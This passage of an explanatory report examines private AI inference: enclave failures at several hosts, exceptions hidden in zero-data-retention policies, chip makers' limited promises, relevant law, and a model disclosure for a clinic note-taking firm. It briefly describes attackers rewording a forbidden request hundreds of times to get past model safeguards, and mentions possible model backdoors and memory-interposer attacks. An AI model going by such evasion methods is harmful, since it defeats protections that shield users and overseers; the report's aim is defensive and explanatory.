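Both models are far smaller than the 32-billion-parameter models for which cryptographers can now prove whole replies. The size of the software is probably the greater obstacle. llama2.c is deliberately minimal, while a program like SGLang serves many users at once, supports many models and changes constantly. A host that switched to verified software today would lose much of the speed and flexibility its customers pay for.

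The proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware and everything else outside the verified program, as the proof of seL4 did before Spectre. They would have helped with only some of the failures in 2026. Nobody could have proved Bastion's property for NEAR AI's configuration of SGLang, because the configuration contained a function that could run an outsider's code. Attempting the proof might have exposed the problem. But a proof about the model server would not have stopped Phala from running a server in developer mode, or Venice from replacing a key before the request reached the enclave.

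### The case for private inference after November

Defenders of the technology can fairly point out that none of the attackers in November defeated the processors' protection. They used an unprotected function, a proxy bug, a monitoring dashboard and a developer setting. An ordinary host running SGLang with the same configuration would have been just as easy to break into, and its administrators could have read the prompts all along, a weakness that private inference removed.

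That is a good argument for enclaves as an extra barrier, but a weaker one for the way companies advertise them, because a clinic whose transcripts leak is no better off if the chip worked. By Miller's figures, Phala handled at most about 0.3% of OpenRouter's tokens, yet it was apparently one of only three hosts that OpenRouter removed. Three removals are far too few to estimate a rate, but they don't support the idea that sellers of private inference run their other systems more carefully than ordinary hosts do.

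The defenders also argue that open code and public records made the faults discoverable, and there is good evidence for this. Miller could show that NEAR AI had never set a password, which the company's own report did not mention, and KTibow could find the Venice flaw without anyone's permission. When Together AI's stored prompts leaked, outsiders had no such records and depended on the company's explanation. Publishing its configuration also makes it harder for a host to blame others for its own mistakes.

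Public code helps attackers as much as defenders, because attackers can exploit a visible flaw if nobody fixes it first. About three months before an intruder used one of NEAR AI's control functions, teemoon had published that they were unprotected. Attackers can sell the flaws they find, but volunteers report them without pay. Miller knows of no private inference company with a bug bounty that pays outsiders to report flaws in this software.

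## How deployers state the limits of their protection

Most clinics choose a private inference service by reading its product page, data policy and contract, and will never read its code. Companies often promise less in these documents than a hurried reader would think. They may state every exception accurately and publicly, but often on a different page from the promise.

### What "zero data retention" leaves out

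In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI gives eligible customers "a clear promise" not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that it still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. Most readers would conclude that OpenAI stores nothing else when Zero Data Retention is on.

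OpenAI's developer documentation lists many more exceptions. Of 28 functions in its interface, 13 are eligible for zero retention, six of them with limitations. The other 15, including file storage, fine-tuning and batch processing, may keep customers' data even when zero retention is on. Servers can also hold encrypted intermediate results from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests.

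OpenAI can withdraw a model's eligibility for a particular customer after written notice. Under one alternative, it then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs that staff may read only if the law requires it. Under another, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read that content.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* has a similar list and warns that if a customer with zero retention uses a feature the arrangement does not cover, the request usually goes through without an error. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for American health data, the interface rejects most requests that use uncovered features. A firm testing its software under zero retention could therefore see every request succeed and wrongly assume that the arrangement covered them all.

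Anthropic also excludes its most capable models from its original zero-retention arrangement unless it expressly permits otherwise, and since June 2026 it has required 30 days' retention for them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. No employee can read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years with any model and under any arrangement. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

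OpenAI has the same concern about misuse but is trying another method, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes. Under its Private Safety Processing, prompts and responses stay in storage the customer controls. Automated systems search them for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic now offers eligible organisations an arrangement in which the data for safety checks also goes to their own storage.

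"Zero retention" then means that the AI company keeps no copy, but the customer has to keep one. A note-taking firm that chose such an arrangement would have to protect the stored transcripts itself.

The reseller OpenRouter defines zero retention as "no routine storage" after processing, apart from suspected child abuse material. The definition does not cover plugins or tools such as web search. Since October, Google has been able to keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days when customers use its models through its cloud service. By default, ordinary OpenRouter accounts can still send requests marked for zero retention to that service, while enterprise accounts cannot, so the same mark can have different effects at two clinics.

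| Company | Temporary copies it allows | Other content it or a host may keep |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypted intermediate results, up to 24 hours | Flagged images; data from the 15 ineligible functions |
| Anthropic | Intermediate results in memory until they expire | Flagged conversations, up to two years; all conversations with its most capable models, 30 days |
| OpenRouter | Intermediate results in a host's memory | Suspected child abuse material; prompts at hosts that keep them for safety, if the customer's settings allow it |

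All three companies are describing what they or their hosts store on purpose, which leaves out copying by intruders like those Dragos found.

When OpenRouter cannot establish a host's policy, it assumes that the host both stores prompts and trains on them, a practice other companies could copy. Organisations that connect their own private models can declare whether the service behind them retains data. OpenRouter records "not declared" separately from "declared non-ZDR" (ZDR stands for zero data retention), so an auditor can tell a known risk from an unknown one.

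### What chip makers promise and exclude

On its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA assures businesses that data and models "remain secure, compliant, and uncompromised". It says protected virtual machines safeguard data "even from the host infrastructure provider". A clinic manager would reasonably infer that the host cannot read a transcript. Near the end of the page, NVIDIA adds that the product "does not certify a workload by itself" and advises customers to have their security, privacy and compliance teams check the whole system.

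In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) list as a technical goal ensuring that interposers on memory and other connections cannot leak data. They include "basic physical attacks" among the threats the design addresses and exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". They do not separate the two by cost, time or level of skill, all of which a safe's rating would state.

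Two months after that white paper, researchers announced that they had read DDR5 memory with an interposer built from secondhand parts for under $1,000. NVIDIA could call this attack sophisticated, even if a customer might call it basic. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke NVIDIA's own attestation, which relies on the main processor's virtual machine.

Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of data in the main processor's memory to the processor's manufacturers. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks, and AMD stated its exclusion in a table in a technical paper that few clinic managers would read. Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts from patterns of memory access, and AMD replied that such side channels are also outside its threat model. Each company describes its own part accurately, but a clinic has to combine documents from two or three of them to learn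 that none promises to stop an interposer.

Intel advises people who rely on attestation to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". This is sound advice for a large bank that can send inspectors to a data centre, but a small clinic has to rely on what the note-taking firm tells it.

Product names can also hide differences in protection. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, when eight Hopper processors work together in one protected virtual machine, the data passing directly between them is unencrypted. The newer Blackwell processors encrypt it. A host could truthfully advertise either setup as "NVIDIA Confidential Computing".

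The white paper ends with a legal notice in which NVIDIA gives no warranty and says its products are not designed or warranted for medical equipment, or for uses where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause injury. This wording is standard, and drafting software may not count as medical equipment. But a firm that sells to clinics should know that its supplier accepts no liability for such uses.

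### Guides and contracts that divide responsibility

In the threat model of their private inference guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker may control every machine and network outside the enclave. Customers still have to trust the host to provide the guarantees that the guide lists, including that the key behind the attestation has not leaked and that the hardware measures software correctly.

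Deployers divide the remaining risks into two groups. Systemic risks, such as a side channel in a processor or physical access to its memory, come from components that everyone relies on, and some may be outside the threat model. Introduced risks come from how a company builds or configures its own service. NEAR AI's unset password was an introduced risk, so the company could have removed it without waiting for a chip maker.

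The guide adopts an industry consortium's goal that attacks on an enclave should not be "economically or logically viable". A deployer who uses this definition should therefore estimate what an attack would cost and what the data is worth. An interposer built from $159 of parts may not be worth using to read one consultation, but a host with thousands of clinics' transcripts is a more attractive target.

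Contracts assign some duties to the deployer. *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing* requires customers to give their own users accurate, non-misleading information about the system's output. If NVIDIA revokes an output, the customer must promptly tell its users and explain how to fix any security problem. The customer must also publish how often it caches outputs. If the output is an attestation result, a deployer that reuses it for a day could trust a machine for hours after NVIDIA had withdrawn its approval.

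Responsibility for a customer's data can also depend on where the customer buys the model. When a company uses Claude through Anthropic's interface, Anthropic is the data processor, which handles the data on the customer's behalf. Amazon is the data processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic refers those customers to Amazon's retention policies. A customer therefore cannot tell from the model's name whose policies apply.

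| Document | What a reader might infer | What the company commits to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's zero-retention policy | OpenAI stores nothing | No storage of content from eligible functions, apart from listed exceptions |
| NVIDIA's product page and white paper | The host cannot read the data | A design against software attacks and undefined "basic" physical ones, without a warranty |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide | Customers need not trust the host | Design principles that rely on guarantees from the host |
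| NVIDIA's product terms | NVIDIA is responsible for the finished service | The deployer has to inform its own users accurately |

### How people understand security claims

In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested whether accurate explanations correct people's mistakes about private mode in web browsers, which mainly hides a person's history from other users of the same device. They showed each of 460 people one of 13 explanations, 12 from real browsers and one written as a control, then asked what would happen in 20 situations.

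Browsers' explanations of private browsing failed to correct most of the participants' misconceptions about it. More than half thought Google would not save their searches in private mode even if they were logged in to a Google account. Many thought that protection against one observer also protected them against others, including websites and employers. A clinic would make a similar mistake if it thought a host's promise to delete prompts also protected it from intruders.

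Technical terms can mislead too. In *"I need a better description"* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people about differential privacy. Participants cared about the leaks it prevents, but the descriptions used by companies and other organisations gave them haphazard expectations, some of which were wrong for the system in question.

The layout of a statement also affects how easily readers find information in it. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010) compared ordinary privacy policies with standardised tables and short texts in *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, an online study with 764 participants. People found information faster and more accurately in the standardised formats.

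None of these three studies tested an AI service. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 users of chatbots based on language models for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* and found that mistaken ideas about how the systems worked made users less aware of privacy risks. However, they did not test the wording of security claims, and 19 people are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are.

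These results are only indirect evidence about phrases like "private inference", so the firm should test its own wording. It could show a draft to a few clinic managers and ask whether the reseller, a host employee or an intruder could read a transcript. If most of them get an answer wrong, the firm should rewrite the statement, even if its lawyers think every sentence is true.

### What the law requires

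Under the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system, which here would be the clinic, and the note-taking firm would be a "provider". Article 13 comes close to a general duty to state limits. It requires providers of high-risk systems to tell customers what level of cybersecurity they have tested and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect it. Zhou and colleagues summarise Article 15 as also requiring these systems to resist poisoned data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause errors and attacks on confidentiality.

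These duties may not apply to the firm. Software that only drafts notes for a doctor to approve may not be high-risk, while software that recommends a treatment could count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk.

Other parts of the Act apply more widely but cover less. Developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. Developers of free and open-source models are largely exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, so the firm may not receive this information about its open-weight drafting model. Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content, but neither duty requires them to mention security.

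The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, so it would probably apply to the firm's phone app and the server functions the app needs, unless the product is regulated as a medical device. Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Later they will also have to tell users which foreseeable circumstances could create significant cybersecurity risks.

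| Law | Duty | Start date as first adopted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Inform companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclose the use of AI and mark synthetic content | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Meet and describe a level of cybersecurity | 2 August 2026, or 2027 for AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report flaws under attack | 11 September 2026 |
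| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Design products securely and inform users of significant risks | 11 December 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Avoid deceptive claims | In force since 1938 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The firm should check the current timetable before relying on the original dates in that row.

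In the United States, a broader rule lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of deceiving users. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should let only the participants read a conversation, but it held keys that could have let it access meetings. Zoom settled and agreed not to misrepresent its security. A firm that calls its transcripts "end-to-end encrypted" when a reseller can read them would be making a similar claim.

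CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas do not mean that either company deceived anyone.

### What the standards leave out

Zhou and colleagues' comparison of seven groups of standards and regulations shows how the question of who checks the host gets lost. Besides the AI Act, they examined:

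- OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models;
- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems;
- the Cloud Security Alliance's threat list and testing guide;
- the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with its profile for generative AI;
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI;
- China's rules and national standard for generative AI services.

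Several of these address harmful components from suppliers, such as a poisoned model. Zhou and colleagues count this as only part of service integrity. None of the seven groups requires hosts to let customers check the model or the token count, so a host could comply with all of them and still be unable to show a clinic which model wrote a note.

OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance all list attacks that run up a customer's costs, but none of the 50 defences in the survey addresses them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that hosts keep auditable logs of the model, configuration and policy used for each output, and disclose them to customers and regulators in a way that protects privacy. Until a standard requires such logs, the firm has to ask for them in its contracts.

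### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a particular property. Engineers have long written them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants, where they are usually called safety cases. For the firm's transcripts, the parts could be:

- *Claim:* the reseller and the host's ordinary staff cannot read a transcript.
- *Argument:* the phone encrypts the transcript for an enclave, only approved software in the enclave can decrypt it, and that software sends the note only to the phone.
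- *Evidence:* the attestation records, an outside review of the software, and the results of attempts to break in.
- *Assumptions:* the phone is not compromised, the app checks attestations correctly, nobody can forge or relay one, the approved software has no exploitable flaw, nobody has attached an interposer, and side channels reveal nothing useful.

Listing the assumptions makes it harder to overlook how many there are. Suppose each of these six has a 95% chance of holding for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is then

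0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

Nobody has measured how likely each assumption is to hold, and the assumptions are not fully independent, since an attacker who breaks the approved software may also be able to steal an enclave's keys. Still, a firm that is confident about each assumption should be less confident about the overall claim, because it depends on all of them.

An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A public review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. The firm can reduce this risk by paying an outsider to look for reasons the claim might be false. That person should see the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

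### A worked disclosure for the clinic assistant

The firm could summarise its assurance case in a table for clinics. This example assumes that it uses hosts with enclaves and encrypts transcripts on the phone:

| What is protected | From whom | By what means | On which assumption | How the firm tests it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript during drafting | Reseller and host's ordinary staff | Encryption from the phone to an attested enclave | The approved software has no exploitable flaw and nobody tampers with the server | The app checks attestations; outsiders review the code | An attacker can read transcripts on that server |
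| Transcript after drafting | Host | Contract for zero data retention | The host keeps its promise and no exception applies | Canary tokens, which cannot rule out a leak | The firm cannot recover the copies |
| Fine-tuned weights | Host | Encryption, with the key released only to an attested enclave | Nobody can forge an attestation | Attempts to get the key with unapproved software | A thief can keep the model permanently |
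| Choice of model | Host that might use a cheaper one | Comparison with the firm's own copy | The host cannot recognise test prompts | Monthly statistical test | Some notes come from the wrong model |
| Speech model on the phone | Not protected | None | None | None | Anyone holding the phone can copy the model |

Without the last row, a clinic might assume that the protection covers the whole product. The firm should also state that it cannot rule out a backdoor in either model it obtained from other companies. It should date each test, because a host may have changed its software since then.

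Patients and busy doctors need a shorter version. A typical vague claim would be:

> Your consultations are completely private. Our secure AI never stores your data.

A corrected version could be:

> We encrypt each transcript on your doctor's phone. Only software we have approved, running in a protected part of another company's server, can decrypt it. This keeps the transcript from that company's ordinary staff, but not from someone who finds a flaw in the software or tampers with the server. The company has promised to delete the transcript after writing the note, apart from the exceptions listed below. We test for leaks but cannot prove there are none. If we find one, we will tell the affected clinics within three days.

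The correction specifies who should be unable to read a transcript, while the vague claim uses only the words "private" and "secure". It also attributes the deletion promise to the company that made it, because the firm cannot keep that promise on its behalf. The corrected text is more than six times as long, and some patients will not finish it, so the sentence about what the protection does not stop should stay near the beginning.

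### How much detail to publish

A precise statement of a system's protection lets a clinic compare suppliers and lets outsiders check whether the claim is true. A hospital can't tell from the word "secure" alone whether an arrangement protects against the threats it faces. One worried mainly about reseller staff might accept the arrangement in the table, while one that treats politicians, and has to worry about foreign governments, might keep its transcripts on its own machines.

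Missing detail also slows independent research. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), which analyses the protection in NVIDIA's graphics processors, had to assemble "fragmented and incomplete information" from various sources. The researchers could experiment on the one open-source component, but could only speculate about how some of the others worked. They still found security weaknesses, which they reported to NVIDIA. A related presentation, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describes one part of the system that encrypts messages but not the information used to organise them. The presentation calls the technology a major step forward, and adds that its proprietary components still make security analysis difficult.

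A skilled attacker can usually discover that a service uses enclaves or depends on a particular host, so a firm gives away little by publishing assumptions of that kind. Opponents of detailed disclosure still worry that a list of assumptions shows attackers where to look, and NEAR AI's unprotected functions were public knowledge months before the break-in. Publishing an unfixed flaw with instructions for exploiting it could cause immediate harm, but the firm can report such a flaw privately, fix it and then publish an account. If the fix takes months, the firm should at least warn clinics that part of the protection is not working.

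The worry about confusing lay readers is better supported, since real browser explanations left most misconceptions in place. Those explanations were short, so the study doesn't show that brevity solves the problem. The firm can publish a few tested sentences for patients, a table for clinic managers and a technical document for auditors. The short version can omit how the encryption works, but it should include any exception that would change a reader's decision.

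Liability is probably the main thing that discourages companies from making specific promises. A company that promises to tell clinics about a leak within three days can easily miss the deadline, and the failure is easy to prove, while "we take security seriously" commits it to almost nothing. A lawyer may therefore advise the firm to publish less. But broad claims carry legal risks too, as Zoom discovered, and a firm that tells clinics their data is "completely private" has promised more than one that lists its assumptions. The firm can limit its liability by describing the protection it provides and the tests it has run, without guaranteeing that no attack will succeed.
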